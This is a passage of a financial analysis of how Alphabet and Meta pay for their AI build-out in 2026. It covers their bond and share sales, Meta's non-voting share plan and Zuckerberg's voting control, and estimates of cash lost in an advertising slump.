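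Meta's advertising depends less on the success of frontier AI. The company could abandon its most ambitious models and keep the ones that select ads, and a fall in the price of AI would make those cheaper to run. But Meta has no other large business to support it if advertising weakens. Only $1.5 billion of its $64.6 billion of third-quarter revenue came from outside advertising, including $0.4 billion from Reality Labs. Sales of computing power and access to its models therefore brought in at most $1.1 billion, a sum that also includes business messaging and subscriptions.

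Meta is trying to depend less on advertising. It plans to sell access to its models and perhaps computing power, and it has launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for individual users. Zuckerberg aims to make Muse use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year and expects it to become highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). If these businesses succeed, they would help Meta through an advertising slump, but not through a failure of AI, because they would then lose customers.

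## Borrowing, selling shares and who decides

Besides their advertising profits, Alphabet and Meta can draw on outside money, which they can raise more easily than almost any other company. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet had a cash shortfall of $9.1 billion, but it raised $28.7 billion from new bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, Rijo reported. Together, these sales raised more than four times the shortfall. In October Meta announced share sales of up to $97.5 billion.

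Outside money helps a company survive a failed bet, but it usually leaves most of the loss with the existing shareholders.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose Harbour's existing business is worth $450 million. Harbour builds a $50 million data centre for its robots, but the centre turns out to be worthless. The table shows who loses the $50 million, ignoring interest and tax.

| Source of the $50 million | Existing shareholders lose | Outside investors lose |
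|---|---:|---:|
| Bonds | $50 million | $0 |
| New shares | $45 million | $5 million |
| Joint venture, with a partner paying 80% | $10 million | $40 million |
| The same venture, but Harbour guarantees the partner's money | $50 million | $0 |

Bondholders lose nothing as long as advertising brings in enough to repay them. Buyers of new shares pay $50 million for a tenth of a company worth $500 million. After the failure, the company is worth $450 million and their stake $45 million, so selling shares moves little of the loss to anyone else. The main advantage of selling shares is that Harbour never has to repay the money, whereas it could struggle to repay a bond when it falls due.

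New shareholders bear more of the loss if they bought when hopes were high. If enthusiasm for robots had raised Harbour's value to $600 million before the sale, $50 million would have bought only 7.7% of the company. That stake would have been worth about $35 million after the failure, so the new shareholders would have lost $15 million instead of $5 million.

A joint venture can move most of the loss to a partner, but partners often ask for a guarantee, as Meta's did at Hyperion. A full guarantee leaves existing shareholders in the same position as if the company had issued bonds.

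### What lenders rely on

Most of Alphabet's and Meta's bonds are claims on the whole company, not on particular data centres. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, some of which it doesn't have to repay until 2065. Anyone who lends to Meta for 40 years is counting on it to be profitable long after its current servers have been scrapped. Alphabet borrowed £1 billion for 100 years in February 2026, and Meta sold more bonds at the end of April.

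Interest rates give an idea of how much advertising profits matter to lenders. CoreWeave, a server rental company with no advertising business, sold bonds in May 2025 that were due in 2030 and paid 9.25% a year. Five months later, Meta sold bonds due in the same year that paid 4.2%. Both companies were spending heavily on the same kind of equipment. CoreWeave was also younger and already had large debts, so advertising doesn't explain the whole difference. On $30 billion of debt, an additional five percentage points of interest would cost Meta $1.5 billion a year.

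Credit ratings also suggest that both companies are unlikely to default. At the end of 2025, S&P rated Alphabet AA+, one step below its top grade, and Meta AA−, three steps below. Moody's rated them Aa2 and Aa3, two and three steps below its top grade. Historically, fewer than 1% of companies that S&P rated AA have defaulted within ten years.

Alphabet can easily afford the interest on its new debt. At a rate of 5%, interest on the bonds it sold in the third quarter would be about $1.4 billion a year, which Google Services earns in less than four days. On 2 November, Alphabet was raising another €6 billion in Europe, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026).

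Meta would find it harder to pay for its plans with bonds alone. It had about $59 billion of bonds at the end of 2025, less than a year's operating profit. If it borrowed another $300 billion, its debt from bonds would be about four times its annual operating profit at the 2026 rate, excluding the settlement with the states. Lenders would then probably stop treating Meta as one of the safest borrowers, even if its advertising kept growing.

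### The Evercore warning

Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI warned in February 2026 that AI spending could push the largest data centre owners into negative free cash flow. They said this would be "a major 'red flag'" for share prices if it happened to the group as a whole (Edwards, 2026, *Big Tech approaches ‘red flag’ moment*). The group already had more debt than cash, partly because Alphabet had just raised more than $30 billion. In a Bank of America survey that month, 35% of investment chiefs wanted companies to improve their cash position instead of increasing capital expenditure, up from 26%.

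But Evercore also described debt levels as healthy, noting that they were below the median for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Alphabet's figures still supported this view in the autumn. Even if its bonds had reached $110 billion, they would have equalled about eight months of operating profit at the third-quarter rate.

But comparing debt with profit leaves out most of what Alphabet and Meta have promised to pay. Meta's future leases alone came to $355.7 billion in September, six times its bonds at the end of 2025. That total adds up many years of rent, so it isn't directly comparable with a loan.

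By the third quarter Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow. That alone doesn't trigger Evercore's red flag, which applies to the whole group, including Amazon, but the warning has already come true for two of the companies with the largest profits.

### Alphabet's share sales

In June 2026, after years of buying back its own shares, Alphabet announced that it would sell $84.75 billion of new shares and related securities to help pay for AI infrastructure. *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) described it as the largest share sale in history, ahead of one by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras in 2010.

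Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group that Warren Buffett built, supplied $10 billion of the money. It received 14 million voting shares and 14 million non-voting shares, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Says $10 Billion Share Placement to Berkshire Affiliate Will Support AI* (2026). That works out at about $357 a share. Berkshire had already more than tripled its Alphabet holding in the first three months of the year. Buffett has a reputation for caution, so the purchase may have reassured other investors, but Berkshire held more than $350 billion in cash and Treasury bills and could afford a loss on the shares.

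The programme also included mandatory convertible preferred shares. An investor who buys one pays Alphabet immediately and receives dividends for a few years, after which the security turns into ordinary shares. Oninvest's *Meta wants to raise tens of billions by selling shares* cites a Financial Times report that Meta studied this structure because it brings in money at once but can delay the issue of new shares for years. The investor can't demand cash at the end, as a bondholder could, so if AI has failed by then and the share price has collapsed, the investor shares in the loss.

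Alphabet doesn't seem to have collected all the money in June. The $12.4 billion of shares it sold in the third quarter were probably part of the same programme, which would mean it was selling some of the programme's shares gradually.

The whole programme would give the buyers only about 2% of a company worth $4 trillion, so existing shareholders would still bear nearly all of a loss on AI. It would reverse slightly less than two years of buybacks at the 2025 rate. When bad news lowers the share price, the company also has to sell more shares to raise the same sum. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, which increased the number it would have to sell by about 14%.

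### Meta's plan to raise $97.5 billion

Meta also stopped buying back its shares. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, but by October 2026 it had made none for four straight quarters, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. Its cash and securities fell from $90.3 billion in June to $82.5 billion in September.

On 26 October Meta launched two share sales and described a possible third.

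| Part of the plan | Amount | When Meta gets the money |
|---|---:|---|
| Class A shares, with votes | $25.0 billion | By 19 November 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred shares | $12.5 billion | When the sale closes |
| Class C shares, without votes | Up to $60.0 billion | From early 2027, if Meta goes ahead |

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026) reported that Meta had increased its Class A share sale within a day, from $22.5 billion, and priced the shares at $625 each. Meta also planned to let the banks buy 15% more of the preferred shares, which would raise up to another $1.9 billion.

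The Class A sale is a forward sale. Banks immediately sell investors 40 million shares, typically borrowed from other shareholders. Meta later delivers new shares to the banks and collects about $24.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). Meta has in effect fixed its selling price up to a year before it needs the cash. If the shares fall to $400 before then because investors lose faith in AI, the people who paid $625 bear that loss, and Meta should still get roughly the agreed amount.

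Some of the demand for the shares came from companies that benefit when Meta builds data centres. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom gave non-binding indications that they might buy up to $5 billion of the Class A shares between them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). Meta could spend the money they invest on their chips, which gives them a reason to buy the shares that a pension fund does not have.

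The $60 billion of Class C shares is the least certain part. Meta had not agreed on terms and said it might raise less or nothing. It planned to sell these shares on the stock exchange over time, so the amount it raises will depend on what investors think of the company in 2027.

### Shares without votes

Meta's Class A shares have one vote each, and its Class B shares have ten. Zuckerberg owns most of the Class B shares, so he has 60.6% of the votes although he owns about 13.4% of the company. If Meta sells new Class A shares, his percentage of the votes falls.

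In May 2026, Meta's managers gave the board forecasts showing that the company might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, found this in a filing that also describes Zuckerberg's negotiations with a special committee of three directors. He told them he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 committee meetings, he and the committee agreed to create Class C shares, which have no votes.

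The committee wanted to act quickly because Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money for the same purpose. It judged that Meta had enough money for its current needs, but thought the company should sell shares "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". The amount available for AI isn't fixed, because investors can sell other shares to buy Meta's. But many funds limit how much they put into one industry, and companies may have to accept a lower price with each additional share sale. Disappointing news about AI would also make investors wary of all these companies at once, so it makes sense to raise money early.

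Zuckerberg's majority is so large that his refusal is harder to justify as a way to protect his control. Meta's shares carry about 5.6 billion votes in total, and he would keep a majority until the company had issued about 1.2 billion new Class A shares. At $625 each, those shares would raise about $750 billion. Gerut reports a similar figure from the filing, about $700 billion.

| New Class A shares sold at $625 | Zuckerberg's share of the votes |
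|---|---:|
| None | 60.6% |
| $25 billion | 60.2% |
| $97.5 billion | 59.0% |
| $300 billion | 55.8% |
| $750 billion | 50.0% |

The table leaves out other ways Zuckerberg's share of the votes could fall. Meta pays its staff partly in shares, which would reduce his share by roughly half a percentage point a year without buybacks. He also loses votes whenever he sells Class B shares to pay for his philanthropy. In 2026 he faced a possible bill of billions of dollars from a wealth tax that Californians were about to vote on.

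Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets out the agreement. Every shareholder will get one Class C share for each share they own, so each share should be worth about half as much as before. Zuckerberg may sell 20% of his Class C shares freely. To sell any of the rest, he generally has to give up the votes of an equal number of Class A or Class B shares, by selling them or converting Class B shares to Class A. But this restriction lapses on another 2.5% of his Class C shares each quarter, as long as he stays on full-time as an executive or executive chair.

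At that rate, Zuckerberg could have sold all of these shares after eight years without losing any votes. If Meta had issued no other shares, his stake in the company would have fallen from 13.4% to 6.7%, but he would still have had 60.6% of the votes.

Meta's directors have reasons to think the deal is good for other shareholders. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) says the company can use Class C shares to raise money, pay staff and buy other companies, and that it saves money because Zuckerberg, with his large holding, needs no salary or share awards. The committee also rejected his opening request. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that he asked for 20 Class C shares for each existing share, plus a pay package, which the committee called "excessive". At one point its members discussed resigning.

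Other shareholders had no separate vote on the plan. Companies through which Zuckerberg holds his shares had 56.1% of the votes and approved it in writing on 20 October, the day after the board did. A week later two pension funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware to block it. They say Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee and threatened to stop Meta from issuing any new voting shares to pay for its plans.

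Facebook dropped a similar plan in 2017, five days before a trial. Holders of more than 70% of the shares outside Zuckerberg's control had voted against it in 2016. Google's founders proposed another in 2012, to issue non-voting shares. Ordinary shareholders cast more than 85% of their votes against it, but the company settled the resulting lawsuit and issued the shares in 2014. Libbey (2026), in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*, adds that Californians rejected the wealth tax in November but Meta kept the agreement. The new shares are due to start trading on 19 January 2027 unless the court intervenes.

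### The case for spending too much

Executives at both companies have argued that building too much is safer than building too little. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Pichai said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that Alphabet could find other uses for any infrastructure it didn't need. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the higher risk.

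The reasoning is similar to that for buying insurance. If building too early would waste $200 billion and building too late would cost Meta $1 trillion in lost business, building early is the better choice when the chance that Meta will need the capacity soon is more than one in six, so someone who thinks AI will probably disappoint could still accept the argument.

The conclusion depends heavily on the $1 trillion, which nobody can measure. The argument also doesn't determine how much to build. Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $13 billion a quarter when Pichai made the argument, and about four times that by the autumn of 2026. The first few data centres may protect a company from falling behind, but the last few cost just as much and add little protection.

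Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta, so if the company wasted $200 billion, he would lose about $27 billion and other shareholders would lose $173 billion. Few people have more to lose from a mistake at Meta than he does. But he might also value being the person who builds superintelligence, a benefit other shareholders wouldn't get.

In October 2026 Meta quoted him as saying, "Our investments are paying off." The results support this only in part. Revenue grew 26%, but without the legal settlement operating profit would have grown only about 11%, because costs rose faster than revenue.

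### Spare cash and overinvestment

The economist Michael Jensen gave a reason to distrust such arguments in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Managers of a larger company have more power and often higher pay, so they may prefer growth even when it makes shareholders poorer. They can pursue such growth most easily when the business produces more cash than it can invest well.

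Jensen defined free cash flow more narrowly than companies do in their accounts. Suppose Harbour has $40 million of operating cash flow and only $15 million of projects that would earn more than shareholders could earn elsewhere. By Jensen's definition, the other $25 million is free cash flow, however Harbour uses it. If managers spend it on a robot factory that nobody needs, the free cash flow in Harbour's accounts falls by $25 million, even though this is the kind of wasteful spending Jensen described.

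Jensen's main example was the oil industry. High prices in the 1970s gave oil companies enormous amounts of cash, and they kept drilling even after taking over a rival had become a cheaper way to get reserves. Some also bought retailers and makers of office equipment. Jensen cited research showing that, between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced more spending on exploration.

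He recommended debt as a remedy. A manager can promise higher dividends and later break the promise, but lenders can take a company to court if it misses an interest payment. Debt therefore forces managers to pay out cash they might otherwise waste, though too much of it can bankrupt the company.

Jensen's theory fits Meta well in 2021, when it had plenty of spare cash and was spending heavily on the metaverse. It is harder to apply to 2026, because the companies have used up their spare cash and have to persuade outsiders to supply more. That should impose some discipline, but the interest on Alphabet's new bonds is far too small to restrain it. Investors may also buy new shares even if they think some of the spending is unwise. If they expect Meta to waste a tenth of its value, they can buy the shares at a 10% discount. Poor decisions then make it more expensive for Meta to raise money,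 but don't stop it from doing so.

### Evidence on founder control

Shareholders at most companies can replace directors who waste money, but at Meta and Alphabet they need the founders' support. Research suggests that this kind of control reduces a company's value. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied US companies with two classes of shares and found that a company tended to be worth more when insiders owned a larger part of it, but less when they had more of the votes. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found that capital expenditure added less value at these companies when the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of ownership was wider. At Meta that gap is already 47 percentage points, and the Class C shares could widen it.

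These studies can't show that control caused the difference. Founders with a very promising business can demand more votes when they sell shares to the public, so companies with unequal votes differ from others from the start. The benefits of control may also fade as a company ages. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than similar companies when they first sell shares to the public, but lose this advantage over the following years. Meta has been on the stock market for 14 years, and Google and its parent for 22.

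However, companies still run by their founders have often done well. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) found that founders who ran large US companies invested more in research and capital equipment than other chief executives. From 1993 to 2002 their companies' shares beat comparable investments by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after allowing for other differences between the companies. Those years include the dot-com boom, which favoured young technology companies, and the study covers only founders who had kept their jobs. It also did not examine unequal voting rights, so it is more relevant to Zuckerberg's ability than to whether he needs 60.6% of the votes.

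The best argument for protecting managers from shareholders is that investors can be impatient. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for a 2005 study, and most said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' profit forecast for the quarter. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore such targets. Meta makes a similar case against shareholders who want one vote per share. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, Meta says that its structure allows a long-term focus and that its independent directors provide oversight.

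Meta's record supports both sides. If Altimeter could have enforced its proposed $5 billion limit on metaverse spending in 2022, Meta would have saved about $38 billion at Reality Labs over the next three years. But Altimeter also wanted lower capital expenditure, much of which went into AI capacity that later helped to sell ads. Zuckerberg's votes let him keep spending on both headsets and AI servers, and he was probably right only about the servers.

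### Who could stop the spending

Meta's other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg even if they all agree. Meta (2026) counted 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares at its annual meeting in May. Each Class B share carries ten votes, so the Class A shares had only 34% of the votes present. The year before, Glass Lewis (2025), which advises investors on how to vote, backed a shareholder proposal to give every share one vote, but Meta's board opposed it.

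Some shareholders have settled for asking Meta to publish voting results separately for each class of shares. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social and environmental issues, argued for this before the May meeting. Separate results would make it harder for directors to describe a proposal as unpopular when most outside shareholders had supported it, though they would not give anyone more votes.

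The directors have little more power. Zuckerberg can elect the whole board by himself. When the committee tried to include terms that would eventually end his special votes, he refused. Directors can resign in protest, which might frighten investors, but he could choose their replacements.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of two people who could remove him, whereas nobody at Meta has more votes than Mark Zuckerberg. Page and Brin would restrain Alphabet's AI spending only if they doubted it. Brin seems more likely to ask for more spending than for less, since he returned to work on Google's AI models in 2023 and has urged staff to move faster.

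Lenders and new shareholders can refuse to supply money, though they can't dismiss anyone. They have the most influence over a company that has run out of cash and still has bills to pay. Meta fixed the price of $25 billion of shares a year in advance, while it still had $82.5 billion in savings, which reduced the chance that it would have to raise money at a bad time. That precaution would also let Zuckerberg keep building for longer after investors had changed their minds.

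## What a fall in advertising would do to AI spending

If Meta's advertising revenue fell 10% below its 2026 level for a year, it would lose roughly $16 billion of cash, slightly more than it expects to lose at Reality Labs in 2027. A 30% fall would cost it about $49 billion. Neither fall would bankrupt Meta, but by the third quarter of 2026 Meta and Alphabet were already spending more than they brought in, so they would have to draw on savings, raise money from investors, or spend less.

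### The cost of a slump

A rough estimate needs only one line:

lost cash = lost revenue × incremental margin × (1 − tax rate)

Meta took in $181.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, as 杨 reported, and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast is $74.5 billion. That makes about $256 billion for the year, nearly all of it from ads. A 10% fall would remove $25.6 billion. If 80 cents of each lost dollar would have become profit, pre-tax profit would fall by $20.5 billion. At a tax rate of 20%, Meta would pay $4.1 billion less tax, so it would lose $16.4 billion of cash, or 12% of the $140 billion midpoint of its capital spending plan.

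The 80% margin is an assumption, but Meta's accounts partly support it. In the first half of 2026, cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running data centres and delivering services, was 18% of revenue. If that cost fell in proportion to revenue and Meta cut nothing else, the margin would be 82%. But a data centre costs about the same to run when ads sell for less, so 90% is plausible in the first months of a slump. With time to dismiss staff and cut marketing, Meta might bring the margin down to 60%.

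Alphabet's Search and YouTube ads brought in about $74.5 billion in the third quarter, and ads on partner sites and apps added roughly $7 billion, a pace of about $330 billion a year. Alphabet pays about a fifth of this to partners and would pay them less in a slump, so each dollar of lost advertising revenue is unlikely to reduce its profit by much more than 80 cents.

| Cash lost in a year, $ billion | Meta, 60% margin | Meta, 80% | Meta, 90% | Alphabet, 60% | Alphabet, 80% |
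|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertising falls 10% | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 15.8 | 21.1 |
| Advertising falls 20% | 24.6 | 32.8 | 36.9 | 31.7 | 42.2 |
| Advertising falls 30% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 55.3 | 47.5 | 63.4 |

At the 80% margin, a 30% fall would cost Meta 35% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026 and Alphabet 32%.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Google's quarterly advertising revenue has never fallen by more than 8% from a year earlier, and Meta's annual revenue has fallen only once, by 1%. A 30% fall would be closer to Yahoo's decline after the dot-com crash.

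However, a year without growth could also cause a large shortfall. If Meta had planned its 2027 spending around 15% growth and revenue stayed flat, it would have $38 billion less revenue than it expected and, by the same arithmetic, $25 billion less cash. Something similar happened to Meta in 2022.

The tax assumption is probably too generous for a deep slump. Meta paid only $2.0 billion of income tax in the first half of 2026, or about $4 billion a year at that rate, and it can't save more tax than it would have paid. For a 30% fall, the formula includes a tax saving of $12.3 billion, about three times that annual amount. If Meta saved only $4 billion, it would lose $57.5 billion of cash instead of $49.2 billion. It might be able to use the rest of the tax relief in later years, but the slump could be over by then.

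A small, one-time gain in cash would partly offset the fall in sales. Customers owed Meta $21.8 billion at the end of June. If sales fell by a fifth, Meta would collect payment on its older, larger bills while sending out smaller ones, which would bring in roughly $4 billion.

Meta's profit would hold up much better than its cash. The company's forecasts imply an operating profit of about $79 billion in 2026, even after the settlement with the states. If each dollar of lost revenue reduced profit by 80 cents, revenue would have to fall by almost 39% before Meta made an operating loss.

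### If advertising falls, AI fails, or both

The table compares three possible bad years for each company. The scenarios with an advertising slump use a 20% fall in advertising, an 80% margin and a 20% tax rate. Without a slump, Meta's operations would produce an estimated $137 billion in 2026 and Alphabet's $186 billion, based on the first nine months.

If only advertising falls, both companies keep their capital spending at the midpoint of their 2026 plans. If AI fails, they stop all capital spending that their contracts don't require. 金融界 put Meta's contract payments for 2027 at $121 billion, and Alphabet had $201 billion of short-term purchase commitments in June. In that case, Google Cloud also loses a third of its revenue, which costs Alphabet $26 billion after tax.

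| One year, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Spending | Left over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Meta:** advertising falls | 104 | 140 | −36 |
| **Meta:** AI fails | 137 | 121 | 16 |
| **Meta:** both | 104 | 121 | −17 |
| **Alphabet:** advertising falls | 144 | 200 | −56 |
| **Alphabet:** AI fails | 160 | 201 | −41 |
| **Alphabet:** both | 118 | 201 | −83 |

The table's figures for an AI failure are too pessimistic in one respect, because they count some contract payments, such as cloud rent, twice, in both operating cash flow and spending. But they leave out rent on new data centres, payments on guarantees, and dividends, which would make the results worse.

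**Only advertising falls.** Meta had $82.5 billion of cash and securities in September, enough to cover a shortfall of $36 billion a year for more than two years. But it also spends about $23 billion a year on dividends and on the taxes its employees owe when they receive shares. If it kept paying both, the money would last about 17 months.

Investors would probably help fund the shortfall, because AI would still look like a good investment. The two share sales that Meta launched in October should bring in about $37 billion, slightly more than its first-year shortfall. If Meta borrowed $36 billion instead, its long-term debt would rise from the $80.9 billion that 金融界 reported for September to about $117 billion, roughly two and a half times its annual operating profit during the slump, excluding the settlement. Alphabet could cover its $56 billion shortfall from the $126.8 billion it held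 at the end of 2025, or by raising new money.

But the companies plan to spend more in 2027, and a slump would then be much harder to finance. Gerut reported that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure was expected to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta and Alphabet raised their own spending by the same proportion, Meta would spend about $213 billion and Alphabet about $304 billion. With advertising down 20%, Meta would be $109 billion short and Alphabet $160 billion, before counting any growth at Google Cloud. Either company would use up its savings in less than ten months. Both would probably slow their spending, even if lenders were willing to cover the shortfall.

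If its AI bets failed but advertising held up, Meta could pay for its 2027 contracts from its operations and have about $16 billion left. It wouldn't need new debt unless the guarantees on its data centres proved expensive. But that margin is shrinking quickly. Its contract payments for 2027 were $81.7 billion in June, and they rose by almost $40 billion in three months. Another $333 billion falls due at other times, mostly after 2027.

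Alphabet would find it hard to cut any spending in the first year, because its short-term commitments are about as large as its capital budget for 2026. It could cover the $41 billion shortfall from savings and still have more than $80 billion left. Many of its supply contracts run until 2030, so it might take four years to bring spending down fully, though it could do so sooner by paying suppliers to cancel orders.

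**Both happen, and nobody will lend or buy shares.** Meta would be $17 billion short, less than if only advertising fell, because it would have stopped building. Its savings could cover that shortfall for more than four years if contract payments stayed at the 2027 level. Meta should also receive about $25 billion from the Class A shares it has already priced.

Meta could also face a legal bill during an advertising slump. Rijo found that the $25 billion New Mexico penalty carries interest of 15% a year, or $3.75 billion, while the judgment stands. Meta has set money aside but hasn't said how much, and it may have to post a bond or other collateral to appeal.

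Alphabet would do worse than Meta in this case, because it has promised to spend more and would lose cloud income as well as advertising. If it drew down $83 billion a year, the savings it held at the end of 2025 would last about 18 months. It would probably have longer, because it raised tens of billions of dollars during 2026, may be able to cancel some orders easily, and could sell its stakes in other companies, though at a poor price. It would also still make a large operating profit, so only very frightened lenders would refuse it altogether.

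Investors were already a little nervous in October 2026, when advertising was booming. On October 22nd, after Meta disclosed its new commitments, the cost of insuring its debt against default for five years rose to a record 1.193% a year, or $119,300 a year for $10 million of bonds, according to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*. Insurance on the debt of Oracle, Microsoft and Broadcom also became more expensive that day, which suggests that lenders could lose confidence in the whole industry at once. But Meta sold shares a few days later, so it could still raise money from investors.

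Meta expects to finance AI with operating cash flow, investment-grade debt, partnerships and new shares, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). An advertising slump would reduce operating cash flow and probably make the other three sources more expensive.

### Oil companies after the price fall of 1986

The best-known evidence on what companies do when profits fall in their main business comes from the oil industry. Oil prices roughly halved in the first half of 1986. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied 39 non-oil subsidiaries of 26 large companies that depended on oil.

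When a company's main business earns less, its other businesses often face worse prospects too, so it is hard to tell whether they invest less because money is short or because they have fewer good projects. Lamont therefore chose businesses whose prospects should not have suffered from cheap oil and compared their investment in 1985 and 1986 with the median for their industries. If they cut more than other companies in the same industry, the lost oil money was a likely cause.

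They did cut more. Most of the decline came in subsidiaries that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. On average, the subsidiaries' investment fell by an amount equal to about 1.5% of their sales, according to figures in Schnure (1997), *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, a critique by a Federal Reserve economist.

Shin and Stulz (1996) found a similar link outside this event in *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*. In diversified companies, the smallest division's investment was significantly related to the other divisions' cash flow.

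Schnure accepted that investment had fallen in 1986 but doubted that a shortage of cash was the reason. If it had been, cash flow should have fallen by more than investment, but this happened at only 12 of the 26 companies. At six others, cash flow rose. The chemical company DuPont, for example, had over $750 million more cash flow than in 1985 but cut capital expenditure by $309 million. Another seven companies cut investment by far more than their cash flow fell, and one invested more than before.

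Most of the companies also had plenty of money. Together they held $31.5 billion of cash and securities, 124% of their capital expenditure that year. More than half bought back shares, and 12 sold bonds to the public. Leaving aside one company that had defaulted on its debt, Schnure found only one, Fina, that seemed short of cash.

A wider problem with this kind of evidence is that high cash flow can be a sign of good prospects as well as a source of money, so investment may also follow cash flow at a company that can borrow as much as it likes. Lamont's use of an outside shock reduces this problem but does not remove it, because managers may have become pessimistic about the whole economy when oil prices fell. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), whose work started much of this research, allowed that financing might make no difference to investment at mature companies with well-known prospects,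 a description that Alphabet and Meta seemed to fit until recently.

Schnure's criticism applies less well to Alphabet and Meta in 2026. The oil companies had enough cash to cover more than a year of capital expenditure. Meta's savings in September would have covered about seven months of its planned 2026 capital expenditure, and Alphabet's at the end of 2025 would have covered slightly less than eight. Neither Alphabet nor Meta was buying back shares. If oil companies with spare cash cut investment in their other businesses, companies without spare cash have a stronger reason to do so.

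The comparison is weaker in other ways. AI improves Meta's ads and Google's answers, so managers would try harder to protect it than an oil company would to protect a side business such as a chemical plant. Long contracts also make AI spending slower to cut. And in 2022 and 2023, Meta cut staff in its main business and spent more on Reality Labs, the opposite of what Lamont's study would predict. A founder with a majority of the votes can choose which business to cut when money is short.

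Even if Lamont was right about the cause, his study doesn't show that the cuts were harmful. Some of the subsidised businesses may have been poor investments that the oil companies should have cut earlier. An advertising slump could likewise end both wasteful AI projects and good ones.

### What Meta and Alphabet would cut first

In earlier slumps, share buybacks were the easiest spending to stop, because ending them required no negotiation and closed no part of the business. By autumn 2026, Alphabet and Meta had already stopped theirs, during a year of rapid advertising growth, so neither could make this saving again in a slump.

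Staff cuts would probably come next. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026 to offset its AI investments and considered moving another 7,000 to AI work, according to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026). IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told employees in June that the company had made "mistakes" in reshaping its workforce and expected no more company-wide layoffs that year.

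*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had explored much deeper cuts, of up to 60% in some teams, but cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents did less than it had hoped. If AI disappointed more generally, Meta would have less software to replace the people it dismissed just when it most needed savings.

Severance and share-based pay also limit how much cash layoffs save. Severance for the May cuts cost $1.2 billion, or about $150,000 a person. Meta pays its staff partly in shares, which came to about $180,000 per employee in the first half of 2026, and cutting that pay saves no operating cash. If each job costs $250,000 a year in cash, cutting another 8,000 would save $2.0 billion a year, but only $0.8 billion in the first year after deducting severance at the same rate.

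Reality Labs is a larger target, and by 2026 Meta was no longer protecting it as it had in 2022. Closing the division would save at most about $12 billion a year after tax, based on the loss expected for 2027. The savings would be lower at first because Meta would have to pay severance and settle supplier contracts.

The table estimates how much cash each step could save Meta in the first year of a slump.

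| Step | Cash saved, $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Stop share buybacks | 0 (already stopped) |
| Stop dividends | 5 |
| Stop paying employees' tax bills on their shares | 17 |
| Cut another 8,000 jobs | 1 |
| Close Reality Labs | up to 12 |
| **Total** | **up to 35** |

If Meta stopped paying the tax bills, employees would have to sell some of their shares to pay the tax themselves. That would have much the same effect on other shareholders as a sale of new shares.

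Together, the cuts in the table would save Meta $35 billion, slightly more than the cash it would lose if advertising fell 20%. But Meta was already spending more than it earned. With capital expenditure at the 2026 level, and including dividends and employees' tax, the slump would leave the company $59 billion short before the cuts and $24 billion short after them. The remaining $24 billion would have to come from its existing savings, investors or the AI budget. Taking it all from AI would mean cutting capital expenditure by 17%.

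Alphabet and Meta would probably first cut data centres that they had not yet started or leased. This would require no layoffs and bring few penalties, and the companies could revive some of the projects later. Meta gave up some data centre projects in the slump of 2022. The companies would next cut orders for servers, where contracts allowed.

Meta and Alphabet would probably cut the training of new models last, partly because cutting it would save little. Once a company has bought the servers, stopping a training run saves electricity and perhaps some researchers' pay. Not buying the next set of servers would save much more. A company that stopped training for a year could also fall far behind its rivals.

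Alphabet would probably follow a similar order, although there is less recent evidence. In January 2023, soon after its advertising revenue began to fall, it announced about 12,000 job cuts but kept investing in AI. Cutting Other Bets would save only a modest amount, since they lost about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Running out of money before AI pays

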